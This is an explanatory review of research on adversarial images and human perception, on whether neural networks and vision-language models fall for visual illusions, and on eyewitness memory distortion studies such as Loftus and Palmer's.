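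The adversarial pictures caused people to make more errors. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, Elsayed and colleagues found that 29 were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the flipped controls. For spiders and snakes, the numbers were 19 and 16 out of 24, and for vegetables, 21 and 23 out of 32. On average, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on the controls (95% confidence interval), whereas the ten source networks got every adversarial picture wrong.

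In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. When the researchers had perturbed the aeroplane towards "dog", people chose "dog" more than half the time, and the same bias appeared in all three groups of categories. Noise that only degraded the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbations must carry some information that people pick up. The bias was statistically reliable only when people answered quickly.

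Elsayed and colleagues claim only to have fooled people who had little time to look. They give two possible reasons why the effect mostly disappears when people look longer. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations computed on feedforward networks do not exploit.

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later raised another doubt. A perturbation that lines up with the picture may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers something less important. Given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. Subtle influences should matter less when people have unlimited time, so some of the original effect may come from the perturbation hiding detail.

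### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could work out how a network would label a picture that looks meaningless. Many of their pictures were "fooling images", patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had altered until a network labelled them as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled "bagel". The researchers told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, and asked them to "think like a machine" and pick the label it had given. In one version they dropped this instruction and asked "What is this?"

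The researchers reported what share of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, because raw agreement also depends on factors such as attention and motivation. In most experiments, around 90% of participants met this standard. The researchers concluded that people's intuitions are a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) rescored the data by mean agreement, the percentage of pictures on which participants chose the network's label.

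| Task | Participants above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Mean agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first choice or its second | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of 8 pictures resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
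| Guess the network's reading of an altered digit, leaving out the original digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The gap is widest in the experiments with 48 labels and 48 pictures. Someone guessing at random would match the network once on average, so two matches put a participant above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 26% of random guessers would match twice or more, and 37% exactly once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone in the first group and half of the second as agreeing with the network, a rule that would include about 45% of random guessers. None of the 335 real participants in these two experiments matched the network on half of the pictures.

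Agreement of 10% is still nearly five times the chance rate. Dujmović and colleagues traced most of the agreement to a minority of the pictures. A few look like the labelled object, such as a recognisable chain-link fence. Others share a colour or shape with the labelled object, but also with many other objects. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

This suggested that people were ruling out labels that obviously did not fit. To test this, the researchers took ten of the pictures and offered four labels for each. One group chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The other group chose between labels that all fitted the picture's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This second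 group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time.

The choice of pictures mattered as much. The algorithm produced five fooling images for each label, and the network was equally confident about all of them. When the researchers used the images that other people had picked as least like the labelled object, people agreed with the network less often than chance, even with random alternatives. The researchers also used a standard attack to generate new pictures that looked like static. People agreed with the network at chance on these, and no picture scored reliably above chance.

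These results partly reflect how hard the researchers made the test. Random labels make it easy because they usually don't fit the picture, but the researchers chose competing labels by eye because they seemed to fit. In a later experiment with pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people offered competing labels agreed with the networks less often than chance, which means they found the alternatives more convincing than the networks' answer. People can see a resemblance that narrows down the options, whereas the networks were highly confident in one label even though the same alternatives were among their 1,000 labels.

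Neither study shows people being fooled. Someone who picks "bagel" for a golden blob does not necessarily think it is a picture of a bagel. In the digit experiment, participants could still see the original digit, and the researchers asked them to name a different one.

### Which one looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested much smaller perturbations. Their Experiment 1 consists of the 2018 data, so it is not an independent confirmation. In Experiments 2 to 4, which used perturbations with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16, people viewed two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

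In Experiment 2, with 389 participants, both pictures were versions of a photograph from the category in question. For a cat photograph, one perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it. People might have chosen the first version simply because it was sharper. In Experiment 3, with 396 participants, the photograph showed something other than a cat. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The unflipped version looked more distorted than the flipped one, but an additional test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

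Experiment 4, with another 389 participants, controlled for distortion more directly. Participants saw two versions of the same image, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example. In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would do well on one question and badly on the other. The drawback is that the question can seem absurd, as when people have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

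People favoured the picture that the networks predicted in all three experiments. On average, they chose it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance in Experiment 2, and 5 to 7 points more often in Experiments 3 and 4 (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with ε and appeared for every category tested. At ε = 2, less than 1% of the pixel range, it was small but still statistically reliable. Because each experiment rules out an explanation that another leaves open, the three together are strong evidence that people are sensitive to these perturbations.

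The effect on networks is far larger than on people. At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that the perturbation decided some answers and a coin toss decided the rest, the perturbation decided 4% of people's answers and about 71% of the network's. Perturbations also make networks change their label for a picture, but these experiments did not test whether they do the same to people.

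A comparison of two pictures cannot show whether people would mislabel either of them. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a viewer 10 units more evidence for "dog" than for "cat". One altered version reduces this lead to 9.9, and another increases it to 10.1. The viewer's impression of each picture also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 units. When the viewer chooses which version looks more like a cat, the 10 units they share cancel out, leaving a difference of 0.2, and the viewer picks the first version 52% of the time. When the viewer names the animal in the first version alone, the whole 9.9-unit lead favors "dog". The viewer will say "cat" about 23 times in 100,000, compared with 20 for the original photograph.

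The researchers asked people to classify single altered pictures, and people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The experiments therefore provide little support for defending machines on the grounds that people fall for the same attacks. They better support Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations carry real information about categories, since people's choices shift in the same direction as the networks'.

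Experiment 5 compared perturbations from convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, with perturbations from self-attention networks, whose design comes from language processing. The 396 participants reliably found the self-attention pictures more like the target category. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that a brain-like structure is not the main reason people and networks share this sensitivity, and that both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

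### Pictures from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations computed with adversarially trained networks, often called robust networks, can have a much larger effect on people. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave one reason to expect this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They found that neurons in monkeys' visual systems were about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as existing robust networks. Changing one neuron's activity might not make a monkey misidentify an object, because its other neurons could still help it recognise the object. But robust networks still make mistakes when the perturbation is large enough, so if the similarity extends to behaviour, people should too.

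Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. People saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and then chose which of nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog, bird or crab, they had seen. The original category was always among the options. Unlike a choice between two versions of a picture, this task can show that a perturbation changes the label people give.

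The researchers limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of setting an ε for each pixel. Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be no more than 30. If the changes are spread evenly, each number can change by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is roughly 20 levels out of 255. By the same measure, two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise objects after random changes of up to 30.

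Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people at this size. With perturbations from a robust network of the same design, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, up to the same size limit, did not have this effect. The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. People were still less sensitive than the networks. It took a perturbation about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second network of the same type.

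A likely explanation is that a robust network relies less on fragile features, so an attacker has to alter the others, more of which also matter to people.

It is harder to say whether people were *fooled*. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer other than the original category as an error. But if a perturbation gives a dog visible features of a cat, one could argue that the picture now shows a cat and that people who say so are right. Elsayed and colleagues could treat their participants' answers as mistakes because people with more time generally gave the original label. They warned that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need a standard of truth other than what people see. Gaziv's experiment shows that people and robust networks use some of the same features, however the answers are counted. Anyone citing the 90% as evidence that people are as easily fooled as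 machines would also have to argue that the altered pictures still show the original animals.

The same problem affects the scores used to rate defences. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures altered by at most 8/255 to fool a defended model. Given a short list of options, the audience mostly agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. Robustness tests would count both as successful attacks, but Fort suggests that some such perturbations may really have changed what the picture shows. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that keeping a perturbation small does not guarantee that people will still see the same object.

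Researchers can also look for changes that a network ignores and people notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with metamers, which are inputs that differ from a natural one but produce the same internal response in a model. If people cannot recognise a model's metamer, the model is ignoring something that matters to people. According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, how well people recognised one model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognised them. Metamers that were hard for people tended to be hard for the other models too, which means that much of what a model ignores is peculiar to that model.

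### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

The experiments with robust networks show that some changes affect people and networks alike, but the two could still place the boundaries between categories differently. Reznik and colleagues looked for such differences by creating 1,008 pictures that robust networks classify differently from each other. They compared four robust ImageNet classifiers two at a time and chose two categories for each pair, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier labeled the picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car.

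Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence. People largely agreed, even though the pictures could look strange: an individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the picture about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures made with it (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%).

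The four classifiers' rates of agreement with people must average 50%, whatever people answer, so that average is not evidence that the classifiers fail to match human judgment. The two classifiers behind each picture always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and all four classifiers contributed to the same number of pictures.

However, the design did not force each classifier to score 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised the pictures as one of the classifiers did, that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. In the real experiment, one classifier could have scored 86% while the other three averaged 38%. The result therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but not that robust networks in general agree with people only half the time.

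A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make or select the pictures. On average, they matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0 points. The classifiers' agreement with people was a little over halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and the level of agreement between people. Pairs of classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as classifiers agreed with people.

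The classifiers that best resisted attacks did not reliably judge images more like people do. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only requires a classifier to give stable answers within a small distance of natural photographs. It does not directly train the classifier to distinguish a lion from a race car in pictures that are far from any photograph, as many of the generated pictures are.

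Even the comparison with the 17 classifiers may be somewhat unfair to machines. The search was for pictures that make robust networks disagree, and these may well make other robust networks disagree too. Nobody searched for pictures that make people disagree, so the 81.3% may be higher than it would be on such pictures. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because the search is so hard to run on an individual. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether this is true.

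## Do machines see the illusions that people see?

Some neural networks respond to illusions in the same direction as people, although nobody trained them to. Vision-language models are harder to judge because their training text explains the famous illusions, so they can give the expected answer without comparing anything in the picture.

### Networks that predict and restore pictures

PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, was one of the first to reproduce an illusion. Its design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on only its prediction errors. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet on about five hours of video from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it twenty identical copies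 of a "rotating snakes" picture, a still image of coloured rings that most people see turning.

Nothing in the picture moves, so a correct prediction would repeat it unchanged. PredNet's predicted frames instead rotated slightly, in the direction that people report. In a version with four rings, the average shift between two predicted frames was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 for a similar picture that people see as still. The researchers took this as evidence that predictive coding is one basis of motion illusions.

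They also noted that people do not see motion in the ring they are attending to, whereas all four of PredNet's rings turned at once. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) found a more serious problem in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*. The illusion was inconsistent across PredNets trained from different starting weights, and they concluded that predictive coding "does not reliably lead to human-like illusory motion". The human illusion may also depend on things that PredNet lacks. *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations* (Rosario, 2025) lists small eye movements and changes in pupil size among the proposed causes.

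Illusions of brightness and colour appear in even simpler networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones, or correct the colour of the lighting. Each network outputs a picture, so the researchers could feed in an illusion and measure the output. In most of their test images, two patches are the same grey, but people see one as lighter because of its surroundings.

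The noise-removing network reproduced four of the five grey illusions, giving the two patches different values in the direction people report. The sharpening network also reproduced four and the colour-correcting network three, but each reversed one of the others. Gomez-Villa and colleagues believe the illusions are a by-product of the training. This is plausible because a network that removes noise has to estimate each pixel partly from its neighbours, so the same grey can come out differently in different surroundings.

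A year later the group tested deeper networks in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019). The simplest networks shifted brightness in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. A modern 17-layer noise-removing network hardly altered the pictures, failed to reproduce three of the five illusions, and showed only very small effects in the other two. The researchers still think any system doing basic visual tasks in natural surroundings may have illusions of this kind, but they advise caution in using networks to study human vision.

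### What a match can show

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, the psychologist Tomer Ullman (2024) explains that shared illusions are interesting because a network could learn many ways of processing a picture. If it falls for the same illusions as people, it may have learned a way similar to theirs. This evidence is weaker if many other ways of processing would produce the same illusions.

Machines may share quite a few human illusions. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys several possible reasons. Brains and networks both have to extract the most informative features from limited input, and both learn from scenes of the same world. The way vision systems compress and reconstruct images may also contribute. These pressures could lead a brain and a network to the same error through different mechanisms. A shared illusion is therefore better evidence of why the illusion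 is useful or hard to avoid than of how it is produced.

Only some PredNets with the same design show the snakes illusion, so the design alone is not enough to produce it. A system can also remove noise without having most of the brightness illusions, as the 17-layer network does.

A stricter test would compare the stages of processing in people and machines, as well as the final answer. Maechler (2025) points out in *Video DNNs see motion illusions* that early stages of human vision represent a picture as it falls on the retina, while the illusion emerges later. A network that works similarly should represent the picture's physical properties in its early layers and the perceived ones in its later layers.

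### Illusions where there are none

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. If a vision-language model answers that the two circles are the same size, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated an explanation found in books. If it answers that one looks bigger, it may be repeating a description of what people see, also found in books. We can't tell from either answer whether the picture affected the model as it affects a person.

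To separate these possibilities, Ullman took ten well-known illusions and made a similar image for each in which things are just as they appear. For example, he drew Müller-Lyer arrows (lines with arrowheads at the ends) whose shafts really do have very different lengths, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He called these images "illusion-illusions" and added simpler control images to check that models could answer the basic question.

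Of the eight models he tested in December 2024, the three leading ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) recognised the real illusions but also reported illusions in most of the illusion-illusions, and in nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". They also called some of the control images illusions. The other five models gave poor answers about all three kinds of picture.

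A person who knows the illusions might also glance at one of these pictures and say that the two squares are equal. Ullman grants this, but argues that the person would notice the mistake on looking more closely, and that the mistake would not come from how the picture looked. He thinks the models more likely matched each picture to similar ones in their training data. If so, their human-sounding answers to the real illusions are weak evidence of human-like vision.

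Ullman scored the answers himself and assumed how people would respond. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested 52 people, offered a fixed list of answers, and asked separately what a figure is like and how it appears. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the images and Claude 3.5 for 60.7%, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then tested each model on fake versions of the illusions it had got right. In the fake versions, the apparent difference was real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 14.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 never did, while people were always right. The models usually said correctly that one circle appeared bigger, but wrongly that the two were the same size.

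This looks like recall, but the models also often failed when Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding elements that cause the illusion, leaving only two plainly different figures. Claude 3.5 got both answers right only 11.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 52.4%. The models may therefore have tended to answer "same", or had trouble with abstract drawings, whether or not they recognised an illusion.

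### VI-Probe: when the difference is real

A larger test, VI-Probe, measures this kind of general weakness and compares it with the effect of the illusion. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, started from 27 classic illusions. They made an inverted version of each by changing the property that the question is about, so that the right answer flipped. For example, two equal lines became unequal. They also made control images of both versions by removing the inducers, the parts of a figure that create the illusion, such as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure.

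Each model had to answer a question and its opposite, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different. An image counted as correct only if both answers were right, so a model could not score well by always saying "yes". It could still score well on the original illusions by always answering that things were equal, straight or aligned, since that was correct for 25 of the 27. The controls show how much of the results this tendency, or difficulty in seeing the difference, might explain.

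GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the original illusions and 4.45% of the inverted ones, a drop of 87.27 points. On the controls, it went from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. The researchers divide the first drop by the second to get what they call the illusion multiplier, R:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97

The full formula uses the absolute size of each drop and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An R of 1.97 means that inverting the picture reduced GPT-5's performance almost twice as much when the inducers were present. Sun and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign that memory of the famous figure overrides what is in the picture, values near 1 as competition between memory and perception, and values below 1 as a sign of weak vision.

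| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

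The results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points with or without the inducers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did slightly better on the inverted illusions than on the originals. All the Qwen models had an R below 1, and most of them did badly on the inverted controls, so they had trouble even without an illusion to recognise.

However, R is only a rough guide to why a model makes errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 22.41% of the original illusions right, so it could not have lost more than about 22 points on them, and its R would have been low whatever the reason for its errors. The averages also hide large differences between illusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's R of 1.01 suggests that memory and perception influenced its answers about equally, but on the inverted Müller-Lyer figure it was right 1% of the time with the arrowheads and 94% without them, which looks much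 more like memory overriding perception. The largest Qwen model got 99% on the same inverted figure and 0% on the inverted Ebbinghaus.

GPT-5's accuracy on the inverted controls fell from 70% to 25% as the researchers strengthened the alteration, although a larger difference should be easier to see. Since R depends on the controls, its exact value should be treated with some caution. The overall finding is still convincing, because GPT-5 was right on about half of the inverted pictures without inducers and almost none of those with them. Many models also kept giving the old answer to alterations that people detected about 95% of the time.

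Another of their tests showed models only the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. When GPT-5 was shown Müller-Lyer arrowheads with no lines between them, it always answered that the two lines were equal. This suggests that it was recalling the known answer to the illusion, although it had to answer yes or no and so could not say that the lines were missing.

Sun and colleagues told models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only by what they could see. GPT-5's score on inverted illusions of size rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its score on the originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. They conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences when it stops relying on memory, but that it switches entirely between recall and looking. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), a competition entry, builds on this idea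 with prompts for each type of illusion that steer a model from recall towards comparing what is in the image.

With the same instruction, GPT-5 was right on 100% of the controls in which the two things really were equal, so it had not simply started to call everything different. When the inducers were present, it mostly failed to recognise equal sizes, as a person fooled by the illusion would. GPT-5 may have been responding to the inducers much as people do, or it may have taken the instruction as a request to say how the figure looks and recalled that instead.

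### Asking how the picture looks

Eiji Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, has since examined in much more detail how a figure's appearance differs from its actual properties. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion appears in a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control without inducers. If the arrowheads in the normal Müller-Lyer figure make the top line look longer, the reversed arrowheads make the bottom line look longer, and the two lines are equal in both versions. Reversing the inducers is different from inverting a picture in VI-Probe.

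Watanabe questioned Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in eight ways. In one, he asked for the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). In the other seven, he asked how the picture looks, either neutrally or after giving a warning, a false statement, some information about the illusion, or the true answer. He tested each model with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) turned off and on, and collected 460,800 answers in all.

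Models sometimes prefer an answer such as "top" regardless of the picture. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose between, Watanabe therefore measured the direction of the answers:

D = *n*(illusion side) / [*n*(illusion side) + *n*(other side)]

Suppose a model answers "top" 100 times for the normal figure, where the illusion favours the top line, and 100 times for the reversed figure, where it favours the bottom line. The first 100 answers match the illusion and the other 100 go against it, so D is 100/200 = 0.5. A model that always picks the line the illusion favours has a D of 1. Answers of "same" are not counted, so D shows which way a model leans when it picks a line, not how often it picks one.

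The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the figure contains a triangle. For these, Watanabe scored each model by subtracting its share of illusion answers on the control images from its share on the illusions. A model that recognises the figure and answers "yes" every time scores zero.

When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Haiku gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with thinking, and Sonnet gave it less than 1% of the time. When he asked how the picture looks, they gave it again, even when he had first told them the truth. With thinking on, Sonnet then had an average D of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). Haiku averaged 0.77 with thinking and 0.55 without, and a D of 0.55 shows almost no direction.

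After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking showed an effect that depended on the inducers in 16 of the 25 illusions. Sonnet without thinking did so in 13, Haiku with thinking in 14, and Haiku without thinking in 6. For the Müller-Lyer figure, whenever Sonnet picked a side, it picked the one consistent with the illusion.

For five figures, the models seem to have answered by recognising the figure:

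- They called the Fraser spiral a spiral even when Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one.
- They reported a triangle in the Kanizsa figure, where notched discs normally suggest one, even when the notches faced outwards.
- They reported motion in control versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern.
- They also said that a still version of the rotating snakes turned. Haiku chose one direction regardless of the picture, but Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction that people would see in the actual illusions.

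Watanabe also told the models, falsely, that the line the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer. On the control images, Sonnet usually followed the statement and named that line. On the illusions, it usually named the line that the inducers make look longer, so something about those images outweighed the false statement.

Not all of these answers are errors. Someone who knows that the two lines are equal can truthfully say that the top one looks longer. Sonnet's answers to the two questions match what an informed person would say. Asking a model how something looks cannot show whether the model would be misled about how it actually is.

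### Do the two studies conflict?

Sun and colleagues found that models repeated a memorised answer after the picture had changed, while Watanabe found that answers changed with the picture. But the researchers changed different things and mostly asked different questions.

| | Sun and colleagues | Watanabe |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the illusion | What the question is about changes, so the right answer flips | The inducers change, and the things compared stay equal |
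| Question | Whether two things are the same, or different | How the picture looks, except for one form that asks for the physical fact |
| Controls | No inducers, with and without a real difference | No inducers, some with a real 10% difference |
| Models | 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

The results are compatible. A model could recognise the Müller-Lyer figure and always answer that the lines *are* equal but that the line favoured by the arrowheads *looks* longer. It would fail VI-Probe's inverted test and score a D of 1 on Watanabe's test.

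Watanabe's result on physical facts does not rule out such a model. In his two-sided illusions, "same" is always the correct answer about the physical fact, and it is also the answer in the books. He included real differences of 10% only in control images without the inducers, where Sonnet and Haiku with thinking detected them 99% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also detect a difference in line length without the arrowheads, but it missed the difference almost every time when they were present. We won't know whether the 5.5 models have overcome this until someone asks them what is physically true of an illusion figure that contains a real difference.

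New drawings and reversed inducers rule out a model repeating a fixed answer such as "the top line", but they do not rule out recall of a rule. A model might have learned that people see the line with outward-spreading fins as longer, find that line in the new drawing, and name it. It would have to look at the picture to do this, but the line need not look longer to it in any sense. Watanabe writes that the gap between what is and what appears to be resembles the way human illusions persist when people know the truth. He adds that it may equally mean the models have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data are consistent with both explanations.

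The illusions that failed do not settle the question either. Sonnet showed no consistent direction on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Failing on such a famous figure might mean that Sonnet was not just repeating what people say, or that the drawing was poor. Watanabe did not test his drawings on people, and some may not work well. Shinozaki and colleagues dropped their own Ponzo drawing because only 28.9% of their participants saw a difference. A better test would use an effect confirmed with human viewers but not yet described in print, so that a model could not have learned from its training data what people see in it.

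## How easily can an eyewitness's memory be changed?

The broken glass example comes from *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974). Loftus and Palmer found that one word in a question could lead some students to report seeing broken glass a week after they watched the film. But about two thirds of the students who got the most suggestive word correctly answered that they had seen none. Many later studies have confirmed that misleading information changes what some people report. Psychologists still disagree about whether it changes the memory itself, and about how often people can be led to remember a whole event that never happened.

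### One word in a question

In the first of Loftus and Palmer's two experiments, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film they described the accident and answered questions. One question asked nine of the students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. The other four groups of nine each read a different verb in place of "hit".

| Verb in the question | Average estimate of speed |
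|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 mph |
| collided | 39.3 mph |
| bumped | 38.1 mph |
| hit | 34.0 mph |
| contacted | 31.8 mph |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. For collisions at 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph, the students' average estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1 mph, so they could hardly tell a slow crash from a fast one. Since they judged speed so poorly, it is not surprising that the choice of verb could change their estimates by nine mph. Similarly, expectation influences perceived speed more when a moving pattern is faint.

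Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 mph might let the verb decide, without any change in memory. Or the verb might make the student remember a worse accident than the one in the film, and the student might then also remember other details that fit a bad accident. The second experiment tested this with 150 students and a film of a four-second pile-up. Fifty students answered the speed question with "smashed", fifty answered it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, they all answered ten new questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed.

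"Smashed" therefore raised the rate of false reports by about 20 percentage points, while "hit" raised it by almost nothing. The higher speed estimates explain only part of this. Among students who put the speed at 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the students had merged what they saw with information from the question, that the cars had smashed. We can't tell from a "yes" answer whether a student pictured the glass or just judged that a smash would have broken some.

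### The stop sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested people with pictures, which makes it harder to answer by working out what is likely. Participants saw 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. In one slide, half of them saw the car at a stop sign and half saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. For some people, this question named the wrong sign. After reading an unrelated story for 20 minutes, they saw two nearly identical slides, one with each sign, and picked the one they had seen.

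When the question had named the right sign, 75% picked the correct slide. When it had named the wrong one, only 41% did, which is worse than guessing.

The 34-point difference overstates the harm done by the misleading question, because naming the right sign helps people. A smaller experiment added a group whose question mentioned no sign. Of 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after the accurate question, 19 after the neutral one and 13 after the misleading one. The misleading question therefore lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with the neutral one. With a different set of slides, in which skis leaning against a tree could be replaced by a shovel, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.3%.

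People might have remembered the real sign but picked the other one to please the experimenter. To check this, the researchers afterwards explained the purpose of the study and asked everyone which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly (12%) now said that they had seen one sign and read about the other, so most of the rest had apparently not been trying to please the experimenter.

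The timing of the misleading question made a large difference. The researchers gave 576 people the final test between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. When the misleading question came straight after the slides, 46% chose correctly, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weaker memory is easier to alter, though even people who got no information about the sign were guessing within two days. They also report that other researchers found the opposite pattern when the misleading information was the name of a famous person, and nobody had a good explanation for the difference.

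### Words that were not on the list

False memories can also arise when nobody says anything false. In a procedure that James Deese introduced in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995, people study a list of 15 related words and then try to recall them. Lumen Learning's *Problems with Memory* uses this example: door, glass, pane, shade, ledge, sill, house, open, curtain, frame, view, breeze, sash, screen, shutter. All the words are related to "window", which is not on the list, but many people write it down or later pick it out as a word they studied.

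Some word lists make people falsely remember a word that was not on them much more often than others do. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all written to produce this error. On the most effective ones, 60% or more of participants falsely remembered the missing word, but the rate varied widely between lists. A single "human rate" of false recall is therefore not very useful unless one knows which lists it comes from.

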